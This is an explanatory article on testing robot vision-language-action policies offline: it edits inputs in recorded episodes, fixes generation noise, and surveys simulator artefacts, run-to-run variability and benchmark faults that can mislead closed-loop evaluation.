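# Offline interventional evaluation of robot policies: testing what a policy relies on without running a simulator

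## Robot policies, recorded episodes and the question of what a policy relies on

Offline interventional evaluation shows which parts of its input a robot's control program uses. The tester takes a moment from a recording of the robot at work, changes one thing in the program's input at that moment, and checks whether the program computes a different action. Neither a robot nor a simulator carries out the new action.

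A robot arm is instructed to close a jar. From a recording of one attempt, the tester picks a single frame that shows the jar, its lid, the arm and the wall behind them, and the program computes a motion from it. The tester then blurs the wall, leaves everything else unchanged, including the instruction, and runs the program again. If the two motions agree, the detail of the wall made no difference at that moment. If the second motion takes the gripper somewhere else, either the program relied on the wall, which is irrelevant to closing jars, or the blurred picture was so unlike anything in training that it upset the output. Anyone choosing how to alter an image has to account for the second possibility. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 41 tasks, including jar-closing, though it blurred patches at random instead of a wall chosen by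 hand.

### Policies, episodes and actions

A *robot policy* is a learned function that takes observations and returns robot actions. The observations are usually camera images and the robot's joint positions, often with a written instruction. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) describe two common designs in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. In some VLAs the vision-language model produces the actions itself, while in others it passes its internal representations to a separate network, the action expert, which produces the actions.

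Zhang and colleagues used Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA of the second design. It received images from three cameras (front, overhead and wrist). Each action consisted of eight numbers, seven for the joint angles and one for opening or closing the gripper. The policy computed actions in blocks of sixteen, called *action chunks*. The robot carried out the first eight actions of each chunk at twenty per second, and then the policy computed a new chunk from fresh images. So the policy made a decision, consisting of 128 numbers, every 0.4 seconds.

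VLAs learn mostly through *imitation learning*. A person or a scripted planner performs the task many times, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match the demonstrated ones. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on 3,600 demonstrations, 200 for each of 18 tasks. A *recorded episode* is the stored sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task, on a real robot or in a simulator.

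A *rollout* is a new attempt in which the policy's actions affect what it observes next. If the gripper knocks the jar, the next image shows the jar in a new place. Testing with rollouts is called *closed-loop* testing. In an *offline* test, the observations come from a recording, so the policy's outputs don't change them.

Three measurements recur below. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts that complete the task. *Action error* is the difference between the policy's action and the demonstrated action. *Action change* is the difference between the policy's actions on the original and altered inputs. Suppose the demonstrator turned the wrist by 10 degrees at the chosen frame. A policy that outputs 10 degrees on the original frame and 30 on the blurred one has an action error of zero on the original frame and an action change of 20 degrees. A policy that outputs 25 degrees on both has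 an action error of 15 degrees and no action change, so the wall does not explain its error. Papers use "action MSE" (mean squared error) for both quantities. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), uses it for action error, while Zhang and colleagues mostly use it for action change.

### What a success rate leaves open

The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained closed the jar in 87.2% of its rollouts, averaged over five random seeds with 25 trials each. Two quite different policies could reach that score. One determines from the instruction that it should close the jar, then finds the lid and acts. The other also finds the lid to guide the gripper, but it determines what to do from a background that always accompanied jar-closing in training. The two behave alike as long as the background stays the same.

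In Gerigk and colleagues' formalization, T is the task that the instruction specifies, U is the visual information needed to carry it out, Z is an irrelevant visual cue such as the viewpoint or the background, and A is the action. The intended policy is π(A | U, T). The shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z), which uses the cue in place of the instruction. In the training data, T and Z are statistically dependent (their mutual information is above zero), so either policy can fit the demonstrations. A tester can tell the two policies apart only by pairing the instruction for one task with the cue that accompanied another.

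They did this with two tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, filming each task from a different viewpoint in training and swapping the viewpoints at test time. Some VLAs then ignored the instruction and reached for the object paired with the viewpoint in training. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0.5, did not do this after training on the same data, and replacing its vision-language model with another generally made matters worse. So inspecting the dataset can reveal that a shortcut is available, but the tester has to examine the policy to learn whether it uses that shortcut.

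Training does little to determine what a policy relies on, because behaviour cloning (the plain form of imitation learning) rewards matching the demonstrated action regardless of the evidence used to choose it. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *PerturBot* and support it with real-robot trials. When they fine-tuned π0.5 on pick-and-place demonstrations, success rose from 30% with 125 demonstrations to 48% with 1,000. In separate trials, a distracting object placed near the wrist camera diverted the arm 74% of the time with the fewest demonstrations and still 66% with the most. Across 36 trained policies, the rank correlation between ordinary task success and resistance to shortcut failures was only 0.31.

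A policy can succeed even without an input that the task supposedly requires. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that π0.5 still completed 51.7% of LIBERO tasks with no instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, completed 69.1%. The scenes alone were enough to suggest what to do. By contrast, Gao and colleagues recount that changing the scenes, in a modified version of the benchmark called LIBERO-PRO, took models from above 90% success to 0.0%.

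Watching where a policy fails does not reliably reveal the cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. At test time the background stayed white, the colour associated with the horizontal pull. A method that compared failed and successful states appears to have identified the stacked book as the cause of failure, but the actual cause was the white background. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a related difficulty. A policy that misses a moved object may barely register the object's position, or it may register the position and still follow a familiar path, and the two failures look the same from outside.

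It is not always clear whether a policy should ignore the background. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the usual ideal as P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that given the relevant feature u, such as the object's shape and position, the action a should not depend on the shortcut feature v, such as a background texture. That is easy to accept for wallpaper, but harder to accept for everything a camera sees behind an object. *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that masking the background lowered average success for every policy it tested, and took this as a sign that the policies use the wider layout of the scene. Some of that use could be legitimate, since the edge of a table helps to locate what stands on it. Showing that a policy relies on a region therefore does not show that it is wrong to do so.

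### Three places to test a policy

A tester who wants to know about the wall can change it on a real robot, in a simulator or in a recording.

Testing on the real robot gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow. Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEvals*, measured 14.8 rollouts an hour for conventional manual testing, with four hours of human work per 100 rollouts. Well-organised set-ups are faster. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports 180 trials over 18 tasks in 202 minutes, including scene resets. But according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real trials. With 25 trials and a success rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is about ±20 percentage points, so a modest effect of the wall could not be distinguished from chance variation.

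Automation reduces the labour. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot cell that ran for 24 hours with three human interventions. Running the same trials by hand would have taken a person about 16 hours. Sandhu and colleagues reached 23.0 rollouts an hour with five minutes of human work per 100 rollouts. Their system did this by starting each rollout from whatever state the last one left behind, which gives up control over the starting scene. For that reason, they present it as a complement to controlled tests. The lack of control also makes it harder to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

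On a real robot, a tester can vary only what a person can physically rearrange. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) varies camera viewpoint, table height and object position, on a budget of 100 trials. A tester could also repaint the wall, but couldn't show the robot exactly the same instant before and after repainting, because by the second attempt objects will have shifted by a few millimetres and the light will have changed.

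A simulator is easy to reset, and the tester can vary anything the software represents. THE COLOSSEUM, one of the benchmarks that Gao and colleagues review, alters 14 factors across 20 tasks. In another, LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera reduced the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 95.3% to 16.8%. These tests are closed-loop, so they show whether changing an input affects the outcome of the task. But their results may partly reflect the simulator's assumptions about light, contact and control.

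Testing a policy on a recording requires only the policy and a computer. Zhang and colleagues report 0.079 seconds for one run of their policy and 5.18 seconds to process a frame with 100 random maskings. A single real rollout takes about four minutes at the manual pace that Sandhu and colleagues measured, and Zhang and colleagues' computer could process about 4,700 altered inputs in that time. The tester can change the pixels of one region, a word of the instruction or a joint reading, and hold everything else exactly fixed. Policies like π0.5 turn random numbers into an action, so two runs on the same frame can differ. Liu and colleagues also hold the policy's randomness fixed by reusing the same random numbers for the original and the edited input, so chance variation doesn't contribute to the change in action.

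The drawback is that the policy's action is never carried out, so a recording cannot show the jar slipping, the policy recovering from a bad grasp or small errors building up over a minute. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) notes that offline validation of robot policies is also less established than benchmark design, so there is less experience of when to trust it.

### What Zhang and colleagues set out to do

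In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues ask whether one can measure how far a vision-language-action model (VLA) relies on the relevant parts of an image, and whether that reliance predicts how well the policy handles unfamiliar tasks. The lay summary lists shadows, textures and backgrounds as distracting details. The paper scores each image region by how much the policy's action changes when random masks hide that region (the Interventional Significance Score, ISS). It then measures how much of the highest-scoring area lies in regions that should not matter (the Nuisance Mass Ratio, NMR).

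The paper describes its experiments as following a "strictly offline interventional protocol to decouple causal mechanisms from simulator artifacts". A simulator artefact is a feature of a result that comes from the simulator's physics, rendering, numerics or control model and is absent from the real task. The paper does not specify which artefacts it means.

They give a different reason for working offline where they define the ISS. They want to isolate the effect of an input on the current decision "without compounding errors from trajectory divergence". To do this they use *teacher forcing*, which means that the policy receives the recorded observation at every step, whatever it would have done at the step before. In the jar example, suppose the tester blurred the wall throughout a rollout, and the blur moved the gripper one centimetre to the left in the first half second. The next image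 would show the gripper in a different place, and the next action would respond to that as well as to the blur. A few seconds later, the policy would be seeing different scenes in the blurred and unblurred runs. Any difference between its actions in the two runs would then mix the direct effect of the blur with the effects of everything that had happened since.

A test can avoid simulator artefacts without avoiding divergence, and vice versa. Rollouts on a real robot contain no simulator artefacts but still diverge, as would rollouts in a flawless simulator. A recording prevents divergence because its next frame is already fixed. It can still contain simulator artefacts if it was generated in a simulator, as were the RLBench episodes that Zhang and colleagues used.

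## What a simulator can add to a test result

Zhang and colleagues do not say which simulator artefacts they mean, so the possible examples here come from other work. Simulated objects can fly apart without having touched. Tiny numerical differences can grow large enough to determine an outcome. Rendered images and simulated arm movements can differ from real ones, and a simulator that is itself a neural network can generate frames in which objects vanish.

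In the jar example, these faults matter only as far as they distort the comparison between rollouts with a sharp wall and rollouts with a blurred one. Suppose a perfect simulator would show 80% success with the sharp wall and 60% with the blurred one. A faulty simulator that turns one success in four into a failure, regardless of the wall, would show 60% and 45%. The drop shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the tester still correctly concludes that blurring the wall lowers the success rate.

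Now suppose the blur shifts the gripper by a few millimetres. The shift would not matter with a real jar, so a perfect simulator would show 80% success with and without the blur. If the faulty simulator turns a quarter of the successes into failures at the original position and half of them at the shifted one, the tester sees 60% without the blur and 40% with it. The policy did respond to the blur, but the simulator's errors cause the whole 20-point drop.

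### Contacts that never happened

A simulator's physics engine advances the scene in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step it detects which objects touch or overlap, and a routine called the solver pushes overlapping objects apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces an episode in which this went wrong. The task comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and the policy is LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with its actions. The robot places a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot touches it. The can flies out and the benchmark counts a failure. The jump happens between camera frames, so the video doesn't show the cause.

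PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses, had computed an overlap between the can and the basket wall that did not exist. It treats each object as a set of convex pieces and finds the closest points of two pieces by a search that works through triangles. Version 5.3.1 rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c as degenerate, meaning too flat to use, when

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23},$$

with lengths in metres. Since $|ab \times ac|$ is twice the triangle's area, the rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, whatever its shape. The small pieces that make up a thin basket wall produce triangles of that size. The search then ends on the wrong points, the engine measures from the wrong face of the wall piece, and the gap plus the thickness of the piece comes out as a depth of overlap.

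Across 99 such events in the can task, the median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces were actually a median of 15 millimetres apart. PhysX removes an overlap within one 4-millisecond step, so removing 21.5 millimetres requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. To confirm the cause, Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions to PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. The code reproduced all 20 of the false contacts they tested. With the threshold from a later PhysX version, $2^{-46}$, it reproduced none of them, and four genuine overlaps kept their depth.

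To find out how often this happens, they built an auditing tool, SimuGuard, which logs every physics step. It flags an object when a contact sets it moving faster than gravity or the robot's push could explain. It can also replay an episode exactly, or replay the recorded actions with one physics setting changed. The second kind of replay reverses the offline test, because it keeps the policy's actions fixed and varies the physics. In the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and none of 20 similar-looking clips without a flagged event.

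The artefacts cluster in five tasks where the robot puts something into a thin-walled container. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artefact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures contained one. A second policy, HyVLA, showed the same pattern with smaller numbers.

An episode can contain an artefact and fail for another reason. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 of 44 failures that contained an artefact, limiting how fast the engine could separate the ejected object from its neighbour, and 21 of them passed. Another 19 episodes had succeeded despite an artefact, sometimes because the can fell back into the basket, and 10 of those failed on replay. The correction therefore raises the success rate only from 83.1% to 87.3%, much less than it would if artefacts had caused all 40 failures.

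They also give bounds that do not depend on the replay. With N episodes, S successes, A episodes containing an artefact and $S_A$ successes among those, the success rate without ejections lies between

$$\frac{S - S_A}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{S - S_A + A}{N},$$

provided that no unflagged episode would have ended differently. Here N is 260, S is 216, A is 59 and $S_A$ is 19, which gives 75.8% to 98.5%. A tester who blurred the wall in these tasks and saw success fall by ten points could not tell from the success rates alone whether the blur or the ejections had caused the fall.

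The benchmark's scripted demonstrator fails in the same way, even though it uses the exact position of every object instead of a camera. RoboTwin runs this demonstrator first on each randomly generated scene and drops the scenes where it fails. In the can task, it dropped 22 scenes. An ejection occurred in 16 of those demonstrations, and 13 of the 16 passed once Zhou and colleagues limited the separation speed. So the fault also affects which scenes a policy is tested on.

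Changing the one constant in the engine raised LingBot-VA's success from 89 to 98 of 100 rollouts and reduced the number of episodes with artefacts from 12 to none. Success on 39 other tasks barely changed (719 of 780, against 721 before), so the repair did not simply make everything easier. A cruder remedy, limiting the separation speed throughout each rollout, did change the task and cut LingBot-VA's success on one basket task from 90% to 50%.

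The repaired engine also ranked five policies in the same order as a real robot did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.40 for the released engine. This finding is weaker than the traced cause because each policy had only 30 real trials, and the top four had close scores of 24, 23, 21 and 20. HyVLA, which ranked fourth on the robot, later matched the leaders in the repaired engine, succeeding in 196 of 200 further rollouts.

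In one of their smaller experiments, Zhou and colleagues restarted each of the 21 failed can episodes that contained an artefact from one second before the first artefact, with the physics unchanged. Ten of the 21 succeeded, because the policy samples its actions at random and often avoided the ejection the second time. A tester who had blurred the wall for that last second could have mistaken the same ten recoveries for evidence that the policy does better without the wall.

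How far this generalises depends on the engine and the task. MuJoCo, another widely used engine, removes an overlap over several steps. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all of which overlapped the basket, PhysX threw the can out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. In the benchmarks that run on MuJoCo, they found artefacts in 2 of 400 episodes of LIBERO and 5 of 300 episodes of RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks.

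They also found that an object begins inside the floor or the table in 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes, though this barely affected success. In RoboLab, which runs on PhysX, objects sometimes stuck to an open gripper. SimuGuard's flags were less reliable in RoboLab and RoboDojo, where fewer than a third of the flags checked were real faults. The audit did not include RLBench, the source of Zhang and colleagues' episodes. However RLBench's engine behaves, an offline test cannot cause a new ejection, because it never executes the altered action.

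### Small differences that grow

If ten of 21 failures can turn into successes with no change to the input, a tester needs to know how many outcomes a meaningless change would flip. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Success Rate* while investigating whether robot policies use their memory, with a method they call the Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol (IMEP).

In Remember Color, one of Luo and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot sees a coloured cube, the cube disappears, and the robot must touch the matching cube among three or five. It attempts each scene twice, and on the second attempt the policy can read records stored during the first. Luo and colleagues intervened on the records just before the second attempt. To check repeatability, they left the records unchanged in some runs. In others they moved every stored number by one unit in the last place, the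 smallest step the number format allows. For a number near 1, that is about one ten-millionth in 32-bit arithmetic and just under 1% in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large neural networks. They also swapped in records from other episodes, with either the same target colour or a different one.

Exact repeats changed none of 388 outcomes, while the one-unit change altered 46 of them, or 11.9%. Swapping in records with the same colour changed 13.1% of outcomes, and swapping in records with a different colour changed 14.2%. The colour accounts for only the difference between the two swaps, about one percentage point, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to +4.4. Without the controls, the 14.2% would have looked like good evidence that the policy uses the stored colour.

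Rounding alone may not explain the 11.9%. The one-unit versions went through the same installation routine as the swaps, while the exact repeats left the records unchanged, so the figure includes any effect of the routine itself. The policy was also close to chance on this task, with 34.0% success among three cubes and 23.5% among five, so its choice was probably easy to change. In another task, where the robot had to touch the right cup after its cameras went blank, a one-unit change altered 1.0% of outcomes with one memory design and 2.5% with another.

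Luo and colleagues separate two quantities that a success rate mixes together. For n matched pairs of runs, let $Y_i^A$ be 1 if run i succeeds with the original memory and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_i^X$ be the same after alteration X. The net benefit of the original and the share of flipped outcomes are

$$D_X = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^A - Y_i^X\right), \qquad \rho_X = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[Y_i^A \neq Y_i^X\right].$$

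If b of n pairs go from success to failure and c go from failure to success, then $D_X = (b-c)/n$ and $\rho_X = (b+c)/n$. Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs of jar-closing rollouts, and blurring the wall turns 12 successes into failures and 12 failures into successes. The success rate stays the same, so $D_X = 0$, but 24% of the outcomes flipped ($\rho_X = 0.24$).

Flips on this scale occur even when nothing is changed. Luo and colleagues ran π0.5 on 202 LIBERO trials, then repeated them with identical instructions. Thirty successes became failures and 24 failures became successes, so 26.7% of the outcomes changed, although the success rate fell only three points, from 77.2% to 74.3%. This policy and simulator do not behave identically from run to run, and most of the flips came from a small group of fragile trials. With flips at that rate, the 95% margin of error on $D_X$ is about ±7 percentage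 points for 202 pairs and ±20 for 25 pairs. An effect of the wall would have to be larger than this margin to stand out.

The closed loop has amplified a small difference, as it did when the blur moved the gripper by a centimetre. Real robots do this too, and a faithful simulator of a delicate task should as well, so the flips don't mean that the simulator is wrong. The different-colour records did cause their flips, in the sense that those runs would otherwise have ended as before. But a meaningless change caused nearly as many, so not every flip should be attributed to the content of the alteration, even though exact repeats in the simulator change nothing.

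An offline test has no loop in which differences can grow, but it still has part of the problem. Luo and colleagues also compared the first actions after each change, before the loop had any effect. The one-unit change moved the action by 0.0064 on average, the different-colour records by 0.0195 and the same-colour records by 0.0236. A few large values raised the same-colour average, and the medians of the two swaps were close. By either measure, the size of the first action change was a poor guide to whether the colour mattered, so an offline test needs control edits too.

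### Images and movements that do not match

A policy trained on real camera images may behave differently on rendered ones, and a simulated arm may not move as the real arm would on the same command. In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, which recreates real robot set-ups in simulation to test policies. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), they identified these visual and control gaps as the key obstacles and set out to build simulated tests whose results track real ones.

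Either gap could distort the comparison in the jar example. If a rendered wall already differs from the policy's training images, blurring it might hurt performance more than blurring a real wall would, or might improve performance by removing a distraction. A small change in the commanded motion may disappear before the gripper reaches the lid if the simulated arm responds sluggishly, or make the grasp fail if the arm overshoots.

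The 2026 study measured how well three simulated benchmarks agree with a real robot when the tester changes something. It covered SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, five VLAs and nine tabletop tasks, and each set of conditions had 20 simulated and five real rollouts per policy and task. The changes fell into four groups: the appearance of the scene (blur, contrast and lighting), its layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object to handle. To compare the severity of these changes across simulators, the study rescaled each policy's results:

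$$I_d = \frac{\max S - S_d}{\max S - \min S},$$

where $S_d$ is the success rate under change d, and the maximum and minimum run over all the kinds of change that the benchmark offers. The least harmful kind scores 0 for that policy and the most harmful scores 1. The averages over the five policies were:

| Tested on | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unseen object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
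| REALM | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.473 | 1.000 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.340 | not offered |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.297 |

On the real robot, changing the appearance of the scene was almost always the least harmful change, and REALM reproduced this result. In SIMPLER, appearance mattered more than wording and nearly as much as layout. A tester who relied on SIMPLER would have concluded, contrary to the real-robot results, that these policies depend heavily on how the scene looks. The SIMPLER row has no unseen objects to set the top of the scale, which raises its other scores, but that cannot explain why appearance ranks above wording.

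The simulators also varied in how closely their rankings of the policies matched the real robot's. The average rank correlation was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. For changes in appearance, VLA-Arena's correlation was exactly zero. These figures are based on five policies. Of the 120 possible orderings of five policies, 14 have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking, so a single coefficient of that size is weak evidence.

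The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to the simulators and less to small mismatches between tasks. When they replaced a banana in REALM with five other objects in turn, such as a carrot and a hotdog, the success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not. They then fine-tuned the policies briefly on data from REALM, and the average rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the simulator's unfamiliar appearance. They warn that too much fine-tuning makes a policy fit fixed movements and hides how well it generalises.

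Even light fine-tuning changes a policy, and the fine-tuned version may rely on different things from the one that will run on the real robot. An offline test doesn't need to simulate how the arm responds to the policy's actions, but a recording from a simulator still consists of rendered images.

### Simulators that generate video

Some recent simulators use a video model instead of a physics engine. The model takes the past camera images and the robot's next action and generates the images that should follow. The policy acts on the generated images, and the cycle repeats. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on recordings of real robots and used it to test policies in scenes that were not in its training data.

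The main difficulty is that the model learns from real frames but, when running, has to continue from frames it generated, so small errors in one frame carry into the next. Jeon and colleagues compared training methods on short videos of a robot pushing objects, using a measure of visual difference (lower is better). The difference rose from 0.055 within the length of video used in training to 0.106 beyond it with the standard method, and from 0.053 to 0.077 with their own.

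Training the model on its own output is one remedy. It produced plausible-looking videos, but they followed the robot's actions less closely, because the training data paired each action with a frame from a slightly different situation. In a test of whether the policy relies on the wall, this mismatch would hide real effects. The policy might send the gripper to different places with and without the blur, while the generated video shows it arriving at the same place both times.

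Errors in the generated video can also count against the policy. Jeon and colleagues describe a policy that picks up the right object, which then disappears from the video. A judge that reports only success or failure would record a failure. They instead had a vision-language model award each rollout 0 to 5 points for progress. They instructed it to look for generation errors in the wrist camera's view, where most of them appear, and to judge progress from the fixed cameras. This scoring credits the policy for what it achieved before the object vanished, but it cannot recover the rest of the rollout.

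With this scoring, the scores from 4,186 generated rollouts of eight policies correlated at 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The remaining errors evidently mattered little for ranking policies over many scenes. Comparing altered and unaltered inputs requires more of the simulator, and Jeon and colleagues did not test such a comparison. In an ordinary simulator, the wall's appearance does not affect how the jar moves. A video model predicts the jar's movement from the whole image, including the wall, so blurring the wall could change where the jar goes even if the policy's actions stayed the same. A tester could guard against this by blurring only the copy of each frame that goes to the policy and giving the video model the original.

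### Faults that belong to the benchmark

Even a perfect simulator would produce some misleading results, because these come from the choice of tasks and scenes. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five popular simulated benchmarks for such faults.

They built a deliberately limited policy with about 90 million parameters, less than a thirtieth of the size of many VLAs. It had no pretraining on large robot datasets and could not read text. Since each benchmark uses a fixed list of instructions, the policy received the task's number and looked up a learned code for it. On three of LIBERO's four task groups, it succeeded in 98.8% to 100% of trials, within one percentage point of the best published results. On the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it reached 92.4%, compared with a best result of 98.8%. The policy knew which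 task to perform, unlike π0.5 in the earlier experiment that removed the instruction, but it had no understanding of language. LIBERO's scores did not reveal this limitation, but scores on other benchmarks did. On RoboCasa, the policy scored 18.8%, compared with a best result of 79.2%.

CALVIN, a benchmark that chains five tasks together, always starts its standard test with the blocks in the same places, although in training they can start anywhere within a range. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting places from that range, X-VLA, one of the stronger policies, dropped from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks per chain, and two older policies lost 0.75 and 0.50. Drawing new task sequences while leaving the blocks in their usual places changed the scores by at most 0.11.

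Researchers can choose what data to train on before testing a policy in SIMPLER, and that choice can decide the score. X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, succeeded in 92 of 96 trials on one set of tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task on 120 demonstrations recorded in simulation close to the test scenes, and these policies together succeeded in 91 of 96. A high score could therefore mean that a policy generalises from real to simulated scenes, or that its training data was so similar to the test scenes that it didn't need to.

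All of this could happen on a real robot. A laboratory that always sets out the same blocks in the same places and uses ten fixed instructions would have the same blind spots, even though its physics would be flawless. Offline evaluation does not remove them either, because a recording of a CALVIN test shows the blocks in their usual places.

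## Why changing a recorded input measures a causal effect

To find out whether the wall affects the robot's next motion, a tester has to compare the action the policy computes from an image with a sharp wall to the action it computes from the same image with the wall blurred. In most fields, researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it on the same day, so researchers give the drug to one group, withhold it from another and compare averages. A robot policy is easier to study because it is a function, so a computer can run it on both images.

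*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) writes the policy as

$$a = F(x; e),$$

where x is the input (camera images, instruction and joint state), a is the block of actions, and e is the *generation noise*, the random numbers from which the policy produces an action. Split x into the wall's pixels w and everything else r. The tester takes w and r from the recording, picks e once and computes $a = F(w, r; e)$. Then the tester replaces w with the blurred version w′ and computes $a' = F(w', r; e)$. The program, its weights, r and e are the same in both runs, so only the change from w to w′ can account for a difference between a and a′.

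Neither run steps an environment, so a simulator's physics cannot influence the comparison. Any rendering faults in a simulated recording are the same in both runs, so they cannot change the action by themselves, although they may make the policy more or less sensitive to the wall.

### Fixing the generation noise

Many VLAs generate actions by *flow matching*. They start from an array of random numbers and adjust it in small steps, following a direction that the network computes from the observation, until the array is a usable sequence of actions. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the output of its own policies is deterministic given the observation and the initial noise. In ordinary use, though, the policy draws new noise for each action chunk.

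Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *ε̃*, derive the result for a simple case. If the suitable actions for a given input follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, an ideal flow-matching policy outputs

$$a = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} e.$$

Suppose the action is a single wrist angle with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. Noise of 0.5 gives 11 degrees and noise of −1 gives 8. Suppose also that blurring the wall raises the mean by 1 degree.

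| Noise | Wall in second run | First run | Second run | Action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh each time (0.5, then −1) | Unaltered | 11° | 8° | −3° |
| Fresh each time (0.5, then −1) | Blurred | 11° | 9° | −2° |
| Reused (0.5) | Unaltered | 11° | 11° | 0° |
| Reused (0.5) | Blurred | 11° | 12° | +1° |

With fresh noise, the tester finds a change of 3 degrees where nothing was altered, and gets the direction of the wall's effect wrong. Using more frames does not remove this error if the tester squares each change before averaging, as most scores require. The expected squared change is the squared true effect plus twice the variance of the noise. This sum is 9 with the blur and 8 without it, compared with 1 and 0 when the noise is reused.

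The noise can be large in practice. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, Lee and colleagues measured an average squared deviation of 5.59 from the policy's mean action sequence on one set of simulated tasks. Two independent runs on the same input would therefore differ by twice that on average, about 11.2, even with no edit. The differences also look systematic, because a given noise sample pushed the actions in much the same direction in different scenes. That direction closely followed the noise's average over the steps of the action sequence (cosine similarity 0.98 for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7). A tester who forgot to fix the noise could see the arm drift to the left and wrongly attribute the drift to an edit to the wall.

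Some policies draw more random numbers after the initial noise, and e has to include those too. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, adds new ones at each of its ten generation steps. One shared draw of e gives the effect for that draw only, and the effect depends on e if the blur changes the spread of the actions as well as their mean. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* handles this by repeating each comparison under eight noise seeds, with the same seed for both inputs in each pair.

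Zhang and colleagues treat the score for a masked image as deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the choice of mask. For π0.5, which uses flow matching, this is true only if every run reuses the same noise, and they do not report whether it did. If the noise varied between runs, it contributed to every region's score.

### The other assumptions

The tester needs access to everything the policy reads. If the recording lacks the wrist camera, for example, the tester cannot reconstruct the input x. The alteration also has to reach the policy, and it may not if the policy chooses what to look up. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with stored records, the policy retrieved a swapped record at every decision in only 70% to 83% of the runs. In the remaining runs, it made at least one decision without retrieving a swapped record, which diluted any effect of the swap.

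A policy with memory computes $a = F(x, m; e)$, where $m$ is what it has stored from earlier frames. If the tester runs the sharp frame first and the policy stores it, the policy will process the blurred frame with a different $m$. The tester therefore has to restore $m$ before each run.

Running the unaltered input through the whole procedure twice checks for both noise and memory. The action change should be zero, but it is worth measuring because Luo and colleagues caution that shared seeds do not guarantee identical execution.

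The last assumption, that an edit changes only what it is meant to change, is harder to check. Even an edit that looks natural can change two things at once. Suppose an apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the tester changes the request from apple to banana. This changes both the requested object and the place to reach for, so the tester can't tell from the change in action which one mattered. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* separates them by also swapping the positions of the fruit. Changing the request and the layout together gives a different requested object in the same place, while changing the layout alone gives the same object in a different place.

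The same method can be applied to a policy's internal activity by copying activations from one run into another. In MolmoBot, another VLA, patching one connection between the vision-language model and the action expert moved the planned path more than halfway to the other object when the target's location differed between the runs. When only the object and layout differed and the target location stayed the same, patching any connection moved the path by at most 2.2%. The connection therefore appears to carry where to reach, not which object to pick. A single pair of inputs could have shown that patching had an effect, but not which difference between the inputs caused it.

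### Observing a value and setting it

Judea Pearl's *do-operator* distinguishes blurring a wall from finding it already blurred. $P(a \mid w)$ is the distribution of actions over frames where the wall happens to have the value $w$, while $P(a \mid do(w))$ is the distribution of actions when someone sets the wall to $w$, whatever else is in the frame. Setting the wall's value breaks its dependence on whatever normally determines it.

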